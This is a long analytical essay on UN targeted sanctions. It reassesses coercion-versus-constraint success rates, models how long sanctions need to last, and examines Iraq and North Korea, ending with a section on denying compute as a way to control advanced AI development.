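| Outcome that counts as success | Coercion (47 attempts) | Constraint (53 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 for both aims (the TSC's rule) | 6 (13%) | 22 (42%) |
| 3 or more for both aims | 18 (38%) | 30 (57%) |
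| 3 or more for coercion, 4 or 5 for constraint | 18 (38%) | 22 (42%) |

The gap between coercion and constraint nearly disappears in the bottom row. Lowering the threshold only for coercion is fair if a significant concession matters at least as much as a minor change of strategy, which seems a reasonable assumption. The TSC never claimed that a score of 4 means the same thing for both aims.

A stricter test of constraint would require the forbidden activity to stop. The scores, which can be downloaded from the Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions* page, aren't enough to show which cases would pass, because a score of 4 or 5 can describe a target that stopped, one that faced higher costs or one that said it was in difficulty. Applying the test would require going back through the case histories.

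In the 2015 figures, constraint was effective in sixteen of about 59 attempts. If the activity stopped in only six of those sixteen, constraint would do no better than coercion.

Some of the TSC's best examples would be doubtful under the stricter rule. Al-Qaeda lost most of its access to banks after 2001 but kept carrying out attacks. In Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo held on to power until opposing forces overthrew him. Charles Taylor's support for rebels abroad presumably ended when he left Liberia in 2003, but other rebels were close to his capital by then. Three cases are too few to estimate how many of the sixteen would meet the stricter rule, but they make six or fewer quite plausible.

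The TSC defines constraint as making an activity slower or more expensive, so it could reply that stopping the activity is the wrong test. That is a good defense of the scale, since delaying an attack can save lives. But it also means that the success rates for constraint and coercion measure achievements of different sizes.

Constraint is also easier to score highly because a target's complaints can count as evidence. Under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook, a target's statement that it is in difficulty can support a score of 4 or 5 for constraint. If the target also blames the sanctions, the same statement can support a 4 for the sanctions' contribution. Taylor's complaint about toothpicks served both purposes. A complaint cannot raise the outcome score for coercion, which requires the target to do at least part of what the Council demanded.

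### Attempts without demands

The two rates also cover different sets of episodes. The 2012 percentages imply 47 attempts to coerce, 53 to constrain and 56 to signal, although the TSC calculated its overall rate of 31 percent using 56 attempts for each aim.

This inconsistency hardly affects the gap between coercion and constraint. Dividing by 56 for both gives success rates of 11 percent for coercion and 39 percent for constraint.

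The nine episodes in which the Council did not aim to coerce matter more, because if constraint worked in one of them, as it may have against al-Qaeda, that raised the success rate for constraint without changing the rate for coercion. A fairer comparison would include only the episodes in which the Council tried both.

The 2012 figures pass this test even on the worst assumption, which is that all nine episodes were successes for constraint. Thirteen successes would then remain among the 47 episodes in which the Council also tried to coerce, about twice as many as coercion had.

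In the 2015 figures, about thirteen of the 63 episodes did not have coercion as an aim. If constraint succeeded about as often in those episodes as in the others, excluding them would leave twelve or thirteen of its sixteen successes, against five for coercion, and the gap would hardly change. Only three would remain if constraint had succeeded in all of the excluded episodes, which is very unlikely.

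### Which targets end up under sanctions

Targets that gave in to a threat are missing from the TSC's data, which makes coercion look less successful than it is. Alves dos Reis calls the remaining targets "hard cases" because they have already decided that they would rather face sanctions than comply.

Alves dos Reis compared civil wars between 1989 and 2013, in six-month periods, to find out which conflicts the Council chooses for sanctions. More than seventy states had armed conflicts in those years, and the UN used sanctions in fourteen of them. It was more likely to do so if UN peacekeepers were already present, a peace agreement had failed, or Western governments had imposed their own sanctions. The intensity of the fighting and the number of refugees made no significant difference.

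Sanctions are unlikely to coerce a party that has just broken a peace agreement, but they may still constrain it, especially if peacekeepers can watch the roads and airfields. However, peacekeepers were also more common in the TSC's successful attempts at coercion, so their presence does not favor constraint alone.

Selection may also make constraint look harder than it is. A target that has stocked up on fuel or found reliable smugglers has less to fear from sanctions, so it is more likely to defy a threat and be sanctioned. UNITA, for example, had time to hide its money and diamonds before the Council acted.

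Nobody has measured which bias is larger. The bias against coercion probably matters more, since some governments have given in to threats, while a threat alone does not cut off anyone's supplies. If so, constraint's advantage over coercion would be smaller across all disputes than it is among imposed sanctions. Imposed sanctions are still the relevant cases for an official whose threat has already failed.

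Counting by episode probably widens the gap further. The Council usually lifts sanctions once a target complies, so no further episodes follow. If the target refuses, the Council may tighten the sanctions, which starts a new episode in which the target can refuse again. If one government gives in during its first episode and another refuses through four, coercion has worked on half of the governments but in only a fifth of the episodes.

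Constraint can have the opposite pattern, because a rebel army that is short of money but keeps fighting stays under sanctions and may count as constrained in one episode after another. UNITA's leader never complied, yet the TSC scored UNITA as at least partly constrained in all four Angolan episodes. Three of those episodes came before 1999, while UNITA could still buy what it needed for its war.

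The TSC had good reasons to use episodes, but a success rate per episode differs from the chance that sanctions will eventually work on a given target.

### Few successes from even fewer wars

Episodes in the same war often share leaders, neighbors and smuggling routes, so they are not independent tests. An appendix in Alves dos Reis's thesis shows how much this matters. It lists 41 civil-war episodes and, using the TSC's scores, counts a target as constrained if the result was effective or mixed:

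| Sanctions regime | Episodes | At least partly constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | 4 | 4 |
| Liberia | 5 | 4 |
| Sierra Leone | 5 | 3 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 4 | 2 |
| Libya (from 2011) | 3 | 2 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 5 | 1 |
| Somalia | 5 | 0 |
| Seven other regimes | 10 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 41 episodes count as successes. (These are not the same sixteen as in the 2015 figures, which leave out mixed results but include terrorism and other threats.) Eleven of them come from Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone were closely connected. The Council banned diamonds from all three countries. The record may therefore be better evidence about wars financed by diamonds than about constraint in general. By contrast, the five successes for coercion in the 2015 figures come from five different conflicts.

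The number of cases would be small even if every episode were independent. Five successes in about 50 attempts to coerce are consistent with an underlying success rate of 4 to 21 percent (95 percent interval), and sixteen in about 59 attempts to constrain are consistent with 17 to 40 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the episodes are clustered. The TSC might answer that *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* covers every UN targeted sanction of the period, which removes the sampling problem when describing those years. The problem remains when predicting how the next sanctions will do.

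The comparison also depends on the coders' judgment. By 2015, they had already stopped counting at least six constraint cases as successes. If they also stopped counting ten of the remaining sixteen, the gap between constraint and coercion would close. A revision that large seems unlikely unless the TSC also changed its standard.

The TSC warns in its 2012 report that small samples make it difficult to generalize and that every sanctions regime is unique. It nevertheless advised policymakers that sanctions are "far more effective" at constraining and signaling than at coercing, and few readers will have applied those warnings to that advice.

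### How much was due to force

Sanctions may get credit for what other measures achieved. The 2012 report found regional or national sanctions in 82 percent of cases and international courts in 46 percent, in addition to diplomacy, peacekeepers and military force.

To account for the effect of other measures, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium scores how much sanctions contributed to each outcome and excludes outcomes in which they played only a minor part. It applies this rule to every aim, so the presence of other measures does not by itself explain why constraint does better than coercion.

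But military force may help constraint more directly than it helps coercion. An army that captures an airfield cuts off supplies the same day, even if the rebel leader still refuses to negotiate. In the TSC's 2012 comparison, force was more common where constraint was effective, and the report does not mention it as a feature of effective coercion. Angola fits this pattern, as does Libya in 2011, when NATO was bombing Muammar Qaddafi's forces.

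When a rebel group loses its mines to an offensive and its buyers to an embargo in the same year, it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Whether the sanctions count as effective can depend on whether the coder attributes the result mainly to the army or thinks the sanctions reinforced its effort. Some of the successes for constraint may therefore be mainly military successes, and readers cannot tell how many from the published totals.

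### Later work with the same scores

Most later research starts from the TSC's scores. Alves dos Reis's thesis is the most detailed study of constraint and signaling in civil wars, but it is not an independent check, because Biersteker supervised it and its outcomes come from the TSC. Alves dos Reis also leaves out coercion, arguing that scholars have already studied it exhaustively, so the thesis can explain when constraint works but not whether it is easier than coercion.

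Alves dos Reis used qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by whether certain conditions were present, to find combinations that always go with success. For constraint, the six conditions included peacekeepers, diplomatic sanctions and a ban on the target's main source of export income.

The target was at least partly constrained in 16 of the 27 episodes in which the Council specified who should enforce the sanctions, and in none of the other 14. Most successes also combined at least two of the three conditions just mentioned.

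The finding about enforcement is simple and believable, but the findings about combinations of conditions deserve less trust. Six conditions allow 64 combinations, more than there are episodes, and Alves dos Reis chose these six after trying others. Two episodes in Côte d'Ivoire have identical values on all six, but sanctions constrained the target in only one of them. For Libya in 2011, Alves dos Reis concedes that the real cause may have been military force, which is not one of the six conditions.

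Signals were at least partly effective in 20 of the 41 episodes. Alves dos Reis treats agreement among the Council's permanent members as almost necessary for an effective signal, since it was present in 18 of the 20. But the permanent members also agreed in 16 of the 21 failures, so agreement does little to distinguish effective signals from ineffective ones.

The number of norms seems to matter more. Signals worked in 17 of the 29 episodes where the Council invoked fewer than four norms, but in three of the 12 where it invoked four or more. Part of this result is built into the scale, however, because the TSC's codebook gives "too many" norms as an example of a poorly stated signal.

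The thesis also reports newer totals, which Alves dos Reis took from the TSC's database in January 2022. Coercion had been effective in seven episodes, constraint in 18 and signaling in 23, the same order as in the earlier totals.

Of the 18 episodes with effective constraint, only two also had effective coercion. Alves dos Reis suggests that constraint can make coercion more likely by changing the target's calculations. These figures give little support to that, since two in 18 is 11 percent, about the same as the general rate for coercion in 2015. The target also conceded in five episodes in which constraint was not rated effective. A real connection could easily go undetected with so few episodes, but so far effective constraint and effective coercion look largely separate.

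Another study shows how easily a scoring rule can change the results. Alves dos Reis describes a 2020 article in which Andreas Boogaerts and Edith Drieskens examined UN sanctions in the Middle East and North Africa. They multiplied the outcome by the sanctions' contribution and, for constraint, treated 13 as the dividing line between success and failure. An outcome of 4 with a contribution of 3 gives 12, so an episode that the TSC calls effective counts as a failure. An outcome of 3 with a contribution of 5 gives 15, so a mixed episode counts as a success.

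The finding remains widely accepted. In a September 2026 brief, Peez wrote that sanctions generally have a poor record of coercing and a better record of constraining. The brief reviews earlier research and includes no new count, so it shows that specialists still hold this view but adds no evidence for it.

### The claim that survives

One version of the claim holds up fairly well. Once a target has refused the Security Council's demands, UN targeted sanctions more often raise the cost of what it is doing, or force it to adjust, than make it meet most of those demands. Constraint succeeds more often than coercion in the 2012, 2015 and 2022 totals, and in the 2012 figures this remains true when the threshold for success is lowered equally for both. It also makes sense that raising a target's costs is easier than getting it to give in.

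The evidence does not support the stronger claim that denial is a more reliable way to end a forbidden activity. In many of the successes for constraint, the activity may have continued but become more expensive, and an army was sometimes responsible for much of the result. The record also does not justify confidence that sanctions can constrain a determined state with its own industry, since they were not effective in any of the seven nuclear episodes.

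A government that would be satisfied with a slower or poorer opponent has some reason to prefer constraint. If it needs the activity to end, the 27 percent success rate is the wrong number to rely on, and the TSC's scores do not measure how often sanctions end an activity.

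## How long sanctions must last for each aim

How long targeted sanctions must last depends largely on their aim. Coercion depends on how long the target expects them to last, because the target looks ahead when deciding whether to give in. If it gives in quickly, a travel ban may be needed for only a few weeks. Constraint depends on how long the sanctions actually last, because they withhold goods only while suppliers refuse to sell, whatever the target expected. A ban on missile parts may therefore have to hold for decades. For signaling, duration matters less than whether the sanctions end for a reason the audience accepts.

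### Coercion and what the target expects

The target bears the cost of sanctions year by year for as long as they hold, although the earlier condition for a concession treated that cost as a single sum. Let c be the yearly cost, r the target's discount rate, and h the target's estimate of the chance that the sanctions will lapse in a given year. Sanctions lapse if the sender lifts them without getting what it wanted, or if suppliers and banks stop observing them.

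After t years, the chance that the sanctions are still in force is e^(−ht), and the target values a cost that far away at e^(−rt) of the same cost today. Adding up the costs over the whole future gives c / (r + h). If the target trusts that giving in would end the sanctions at once, it concedes when

c / (r + h) > V,

where V is still the value it places on the disputed policy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 10, c is 2 and r is 0.05. A target that sees a 5 percent yearly chance of lapse (h = 0.05) expects holding out to cost it 2 / 0.10, or 20, so it concedes. If it thinks the chance is 25 percent, the expected cost is 2 / 0.30, or about 6.7, and it holds out, even though the sanctions hurt just as much each year. The target's decision changes at h = 0.15, when sanctions last just under seven years on average.

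This condition does not include how long the sanctions actually last. A sender could maintain them for thirty years against a target that always expects them to collapse the following year, and bear the full burden of doing so without getting a concession. If nothing changes, the target faces the same choice every year, so it gives in at the start or never. Persistence helps coercion only when it changes something, usually the target's estimate of h.

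A target can base that estimate partly on past cases. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) covers 399 cases of sanctions by the UN, the EU, the United States and regional organizations, and senders had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018. The project's web page, GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, reports that less than a third of cases ended with the target's complete acquiescence, so at least four in ten ended without it. Some of those endings were compromises, but a target that knows these figures has a reason to wait.

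The target can also look for clues in the sender's domestic politics. According to Peez's figures, about 70 percent of EU citizens supported the sanctions on Russia in spring 2026, a share that had held steady since the invasion. That should lower Moscow's estimate of h. But support ranged from over 90 percent in Denmark and Sweden to between 30 and 45 percent in Cyprus, Greece, Bulgaria and Hungary. Since EU foreign policy requires unanimity, Moscow has more reason to watch the reluctant members than the EU average.

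In May 2026 the Trump administration temporarily allowed purchases of Russian oil because the war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised energy costs. Peez writes that this weakened the constraining and signaling purposes of the sanctions. It probably hurt coercion too, because it showed Moscow that Washington might relax the pressure for reasons unrelated to Ukraine.

### Why concessions tend to come early

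About 40 percent of successful sanctions succeed within a year, according to figures that Biersteker and van Bergeijk take from Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*. An earlier version of that article, *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (2012), uses the Hufbauer dataset to show how long successful and failed sanctions since 1945 lasted:

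| Duration | Share of successes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 41% | 17% |
| One to two years | 14% | 6% |
| Two to three years | 9% | 15% |
| Longer | 37% | 62% |

These shares allow a rough estimate of the chance of success in each year. Suppose 100 of 300 sanctions eventually succeed, which is close to the one-in-three rate in the same dataset. Then 41 of the 300, or 14 percent, succeed in the first year. Of the 225 still in force a year later, 14, or 6 percent, succeed in the second year. In the third year the chance is about 5 percent. A little under a quarter of the sanctions that remain after that succeed, spread over all the later years.

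Dizaji and van Bergeijk attribute the pattern to economic adjustment. If an embargo stops the trade of a country that exports oil and imports grain, the country at first has far too much oil and too little grain. Over the next few years, workers and money move into farming. The country stays poorer than it was before the embargo, but it does better than in the first months.

Adjustment also makes complying less attractive. If trade resumed, cheap foreign grain would ruin the new farms, and moving the workers back into oil would cost money again. Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that adjustment has a political effect, since people conclude that the worst is over when growth returns, even from a low level. They advise senders to deliberate briefly, act fast and use unfamiliar measures, so that the target cannot adjust in advance.

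Dizaji and van Bergeijk looked for this fading effect in Iran. They used annual data from 1961 to 2008 to estimate how a fall in oil income affects the economy and then the political system, measured on a scale from autocracy to democracy. Lower oil income pushed Iran toward democracy, but the effect was statistically significant only in the first two years and reversed after six or seven years.

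The study is better evidence about economic adjustment than about concessions. It treats an oil boycott as a fall in oil income, but most such falls in the data had other causes. The political change it examines is a shift toward democracy, which is different from giving up a nuclear program. The estimates are also uncertain because they rely on only 48 years of data.

Another explanation fits the table just as well. The least determined targets give in first, so those still holding out after three years are the most stubborn. The yearly success rate would then fall even if sanctions hurt as much in the tenth year as in the first. Both adjustment and this sorting probably occur, but the distinction matters to a sender because only adjustment weakens the pressure on each target over time.

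Some of the long cases in the data were also still in force and might yet succeed. Dizaji and van Bergeijk acknowledge this but cite an analysis that found the same effect of duration in finished and continuing sanctions.

How quickly sanctions appear to work also depends on the starting date. The interim nuclear agreement Iran signed in November 2013 came nearly seven years after the first UN sanctions, but it was an early success if counted from the EU's oil embargo, which had taken full effect only sixteen months before.

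Sanctions can also fail because the target adapts, even if the sender intends to persist. In the illustration above, suppose the yearly cost to the target shrinks by 5 percent a year as it adapts. This affects the calculation in the same way as a higher chance of lapse, so the expected cost becomes c / (r + h + 0.05). The target first estimates h at 0.25 and refuses to concede. Had it known at the start that h was really 0.05, it would have expected a cost of 13.3 and conceded. But that figure also shrinks by 5 percent a year, and after six years it is below 10. If the sender needs longer than that to prove that it will persist, the remaining expected cost will be too low to make the target concede.

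Late success is still possible if the terms change, as they did before Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects after seven years.

### Constraint and the time it buys

To constrain a target, a sender must keep goods away from it, whether or not the target is persuaded. The fuel embargo in the earlier example limited a militia that burned its supply every month, and that kind of limit ends when deliveries resume. A target that is stockpiling, for example to get enough parts for a weapons program, cannot recover the time it lost, even after deliveries resume.

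Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program needs 100,000 units of a component and can buy 50,000 a year, so it takes two years. The sender blocks sales for three years, and 10 percent of the normal purchases leak through. The target receives 15,000 units during the ban and needs another 1.7 years to buy the rest. It finishes after 4.7 years, which is a delay of 2.7 years. In general, a ban of D years with leakage ℓ causes a delay of

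D(1 − ℓ),

provided the target does not finish while the ban is in force.

Home production changes this a great deal. If the target makes H units a year during the ban, and M is what it could otherwise buy, the delay becomes

D(1 − ℓ − H/M).

With 20,000 homemade units a year, the three-year ban delays the program by only 1.5 years. More important, the target now obtains 25,000 units a year in spite of the ban, so it finishes in four years even if the sender never relents:

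| Length of the ban | Delay with 10% leakage | Delay with 10% leakage and home production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 9 years | 2 years |
| Permanent | 18 years | 2 years |

Extending the ban past the fourth year adds nothing to the right-hand column. The sender would do better to prevent the target from making the component in the first place, for example by withholding the machines that produce it.

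The illustration understates the delay from a ban in one respect, because it assumes that home production can start at once. A real factory may take years to build and turn out poor parts at first, so the early years of a ban usually cause more delay than the later ones. But engineers may find a design that needs fewer parts, which shortens the delay.

How long a target expects a ban to last also affects how well the ban constrains it. A target that expects the ban to end in two years has little reason to build a factory that takes three years to complete, but one that expects it to last for decades should start building immediately. A vow never to relent therefore makes coercion more credible but also gives the target more reason to escape the constraint.

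The value of the delay depends on what happens during it. A war may end, a government may fall, or the sender may build defenses. If none of this happens, the sender has only postponed the danger and must keep the restrictions in place, as CoCom's members did for 45 years.

Long sanctions have not always failed. Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions last significantly longer when the sender invests in monitoring them. A long duration suggests that the target is still refusing if the aim is coercion, but if the aim is constraint, it may mean that the sender has found a way to keep the ban working. Statistics that combine the two aims will make some successful embargoes look like failures.

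### How long a signal has to last

Sanctions meant to signal may not need to last long, because the Security Council can state a norm on the day it votes. Keeping them in place mainly preserves the stigma and shows that the sender still cares about the issue after news coverage ends.

*How do international sanctions end?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) describes ending sanctions as a sign, which others may dispute, that the sender's visible disapproval is over. Sanctions meant to signal should therefore last at least as long as the breach, unless the sender can explain why it is stopping earlier. Three months of sanctions may be enough if the breach ends by then.

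Governments considering a similar breach have reason to care how many years sanctions last, because that determines how much sanctions would cost them. In the coercion example, sanctions with a 5 percent yearly chance of lapse have an expected cost of 20, against 6.7 when the chance is 25 percent. A government that sees a 40 percent risk of being sanctioned therefore faces an expected penalty of 8 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Abandoning sanctions on one violator can thus weaken deterrence of the next, even if the sender is just as likely to impose them again.

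Sanctions meant to signal support for a norm can also last too long. If they continue after the target has corrected its conduct, onlookers may conclude that they express hostility to the country and have little to do with the norm.

### How sanctions end and whom they need

The three aims call for different endings and different partners:

| Aim | When the sender can stop | Whose participation matters most |
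|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The target has met the demand | Its large trading partners and the banks that handle its money |
| Constraint | The danger has passed, or other safeguards have replaced the ban | Every supplier that could fill the gap |
| Signaling | The breach has ended, or the sender has a good public reason to stop | As many states as possible, especially those whose opinion the target values |

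If countries that account for 80 percent of a target's trade join sanctions, the target can still trade with the rest, but it loses a great deal at first, which may be enough to make it give in. Constraint requires wider participation. If ten countries make a missile part and nine refuse to sell it, the tenth may be able to supply everything the target needs, though probably at a higher price. Constraint is therefore most practical for goods that few countries can make, such as advanced chips.

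A country that does not trade with the target can still be a valuable partner in sending a signal. Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that UN sanctions have more legitimacy than those of a single state, and that a regional organization has more legitimacy when it sanctions a member than when it sanctions an outsider. An audience may therefore learn more from a small neighbor's condemnation than from that of a distant great power that has opposed the target for years.

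Clear conditions for ending sanctions help most with coercion, because the target can see what it has to do. Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions end sooner when these conditions are clearly stated and last longer when the goals change. The first result could also arise because senders set clear conditions mainly in disputes that are easier to settle.

A sender that keeps its promise to lift sanctions may still be unable to deliver full relief. Peez notes that banks and firms often stay away after governments lift sanctions, because the rules remain confusing or the country looks risky. A target that foresees this will count on only part of the benefit. Sanctions meant to constrain have the opposite problem, because lifting a ban can let a stockpile grow within months, long before anyone knows whether the danger has passed.

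Sanctions without an expiry date continue until the Security Council votes to end them, so any of its five permanent members can keep them in force with a veto. This makes a constraint more durable, at least formally, but it undermines coercion because one hostile permanent member can block the relief that the others have promised.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offered a way around the second problem. A participant that thought Iran had broken the agreement could start a process that restored the old UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a veto could not stop this, lifting the sanctions was less risky for the senders. Britain, France and Germany used the process in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections.

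### Iraq, 1990–2003

The sanctions on Iraq are useful for testing whether the length of sanctions affects each aim as described above. They lasted nearly thirteen years, their purpose shifted during that time, and investigators later searched the country to find out what the sanctions had achieved. But because they were comprehensive, they cannot be used to judge how well targeted sanctions work.

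The UN sanctions on Iraq began in nearly ideal conditions for coercion. The Security Council cut off almost all of Iraq's trade within four days of the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and van Bergeijk (2019) calls the embargo almost watertight. Iraq still refused to withdraw, and a military coalition drove its army out early the next year.

The sanctions had been in force for less than six months when the war began, so nobody knows whether more time would have helped. *What the Duelfer report actually says* reproduces passages in which the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, concludes that Iraq was defiant partly because Saddam Hussein initially believed the UN sanctions would not last. The coercion model would predict such defiance, since even a crushing embargo can look bearable if the target thinks it is likely enough to lapse.

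Saddam later gave up that belief, which should have made him more willing to concede. But by then he had reason to doubt that compliance would bring relief. The Council's ceasefire resolution of 1991 promised to lift the sanctions once Iraq had disarmed. MERIP's *Sanctions Renewed on Iraq* (2002) reports that the main American officials would not commit to honoring this promise if inspectors found that Iraq had disarmed. In March 2001 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, went no further than saying that the United States "may look at lifting sanctions" if Iraq let the inspectors in. A year later the Bush administration was speaking openly of ending Saddam's regime.

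The US government had made it seem almost certain that the sanctions would continue whether or not Iraq complied, so the harm they caused no longer gave Saddam much reason to give in, however long they lasted.

Iraq made concessions while it still hoped for relief from sanctions. *Containing Iraq* (Lopez and Cortright 2004) reports that Iraqi leaders told UN officials in 1992 that they wanted firm assurances about the sanctions before they would accept permanent weapons monitoring. They accepted the monitoring in November 1993 without those assurances. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN's inspectors, encouraged the hope of relief. He used it again in 1995, when he warned that the sanctions were unlikely to be lifted unless Iraq disclosed its work on the nerve agent VX.

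Russia and France wanted the Council at least to acknowledge Iraq's acceptance of monitoring, but the United States and Britain blocked even that. Ekeus had to tell the Iraqis that they would get nothing until they had complied in full. Cooperation broke down in 1998, and the inspectors left shortly before four days of American and British bombing that December. According to a 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal, Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's closest aides, later told its author that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. If that was the choice, Iraq lost very little by giving up the inspectors' goodwill.

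The sanctions on Iraq worked much better as a constraint. Lopez and Cortright cite State Department estimates that Iraq spent more than $15 billion on its military in 1989 but under $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil under the UN's oil-for-food program, but the proceeds went into a UN-controlled account. Iraq also made about $10.1 billion illegally from 1997 to 2002, equal to about 15 percent of the program's earnings. Most of this illegal income went to the army, the security services, palaces and bribes.

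Many countries also worked hard to enforce the sanctions. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships over ten years, and in 1995 a tip from Israeli intelligence led American officials to 115 missile gyroscopes on their way through Jordan. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no sign of renewed nuclear work.

Lopez and Cortright probably give the sanctions on Iraq somewhat too much credit. They estimate that by 1998 Iraq had imported $47 billion less in arms than it would have at its 1980s pace, but it was at war with Iran for most of that decade. Bombing and UN inspectors also destroyed many of the arms it already had. The strongest argument for the sanctions is that they kept Iraq from replacing those losses, and the state of its army in 2003 supports this.

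Analysts disagree about whether this constraint could have lasted. Support for the embargo began to unravel in the late 1990s, partly because Baghdad used the suffering of Iraqi civilians to argue for ending it. In May 2002 the Council tried to save the embargo by focusing it on weapons and related goods. Lopez and Cortright think this reform could have kept Iraq contained for a long time. Kenneth Pollack, an American analyst who had supported the invasion, thought containment would soon have collapsed. The invasion came less than a year after the reform, too soon to show who was right.

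In principle, monitoring could have continued to constrain Iraq after the sanctions ended. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild the weapons programs once the sanctions were gone, although it found no formal plan. Demetrius Perricos, the UN's chief weapons inspector, objected in Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* that the Security Council had already required open-ended monitoring after sanctions. But Iraq had accepted monitors under the pressure of sanctions and in the hope of relief. Once Iraq had that relief, the Council would have needed another way to make it keep the monitors.

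*Easier In than Out*, a study of how the embargo on Iraq ended, places it among sanctions that governments adopted hastily and without a long-term exit strategy. The lack of a plan also made the signal less clear. The embargo at first signaled the Council's condemnation of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Iraq lost Kuwait in 1991 and recognized its border in 1994, but the embargo continued for almost another decade over weapons, and many people outside Iraq came to associate it more with hungry children than with the invasion.

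### North Korea

UN sanctions on North Korea began in October 2006, after its first nuclear test. They have no expiry date, and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them. Legally, they are about as durable as sanctions can be, but enforcement has become much weaker.

The sanctions have not persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. It carried out five more nuclear tests by September 2017, and its government still rejects the demand. In September 2026 the foreign ministry said no new sanctions would block the country's development, according to *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Daily Maverick. The next month it said pressure would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions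 as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, since a government that wants relief has reason to pretend that sanctions are useless. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, about two years after the Council had begun banning North Korea's main exports, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle nuclear facilities at Yongbyon in exchange for relief from some of the harshest sanctions. The talks failed because the two sides could not agree on how much to trade. The offer suggests that the sanctions hurt enough for Kim to bargain over them, but not enough to make him surrender the whole arsenal.

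Since then Kim has had more reason to expect enforcement to lapse. A UN panel of experts used to report on violations, but the Security Council had to renew its mandate every year. Russia could not repeal the sanctions alone, but in March 2024 it ended the panel's monitoring by vetoing the renewal.

Eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024 (joint statement in Mr. Sanctions, *September 16, 2026*, 2026). The team can investigate and publish, but it does not speak for the Council. China and Russia are not members, although a denial strategy needs their cooperation most because they border North Korea and can supply almost anything it wants.

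In 2017 the UN Security Council barred North Koreans from earning income in other countries and required governments to send home those working abroad by 2019. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China, and 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia, some of them on student visas and some building military drones.

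These estimates come partly from governments that impose the sanctions, and the ranges are wide. The number of workers in China, for instance, could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000. But even if the lower figures are right, two permanent members of the Council are tolerating a trade they voted to ban.

North Korea is also shipping coal by sea again. A South Korean human rights group counted 3,756 large ships, including some that carried other cargo, in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025 despite a complete ban, and the human rights group calls this a bare minimum.

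Chinese customs recorded about 22 million tons of North Korean coal in 2016, the last full year before the ban. If the intelligence estimate is roughly right, the coal getting through is about 7 percent of that amount, and the ban still prevents most of the old trade. But the growth in shipping means the estimate could be far too low, which is harder to check without the UN panel, and in that case the ban may be failing.

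The human rights group links the growth in trade to the loss of the panel, but comparing 2019 with 2025 cannot show that one caused the other. Russia needs North Korean weapons, soldiers and workers for its war in Ukraine, which gives it a motive both to veto the panel and to trade more. The end of monitoring probably made violations easier, but many of them might have happened anyway.

North Korea has had a nuclear weapon for two decades and makes its own nuclear material, so even strict enforcement could no longer keep it from acquiring one. As in the illustration with home production, more years of denial add little to the original delay. Sanctions can still limit the money and foreign parts available for more warheads and missiles, but to do so they must last as long as the program does.

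The signal has also weakened. Russia and China voted for the sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2017, so a government considering nuclear weapons could see that every major power objected. In October 2026, the eleven governments and the European Union called for continued enforcement. Such a government today would see that Russia did not join that call, and that North Korea had gained a powerful partner without giving up its weapons.

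## Whether AI enforcement aims at denying compute or changing conduct

Efforts to stop nuclear programs focus on a few hard-to-make things that a bomb requires, such as centrifuges. Governments and researchers who want to control advanced AI have looked for a similar bottleneck, and most have chosen compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Cutting off compute can constrain a target or coerce it, depending on what the sender demands and how many chips the target already has.

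### Why compute is the usual target

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Algorithms and finished models are information that anyone can copy, so a government can do little about a model once its developer has published it. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a company needs thousands of them to train a leading model.

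The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few firms, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need.

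Scher and his coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. Their report contains a draft treaty for that purpose, so they have some reason to conclude that chips are easy to control. Even so, they expect that groups of fewer than 100 H100s, the Nvidia chip they use as a unit, would be quite difficult to find, and they are unsure about groups of 1,000. Intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000, and one with more than 100,000 is hard to hide because of its size and power use.

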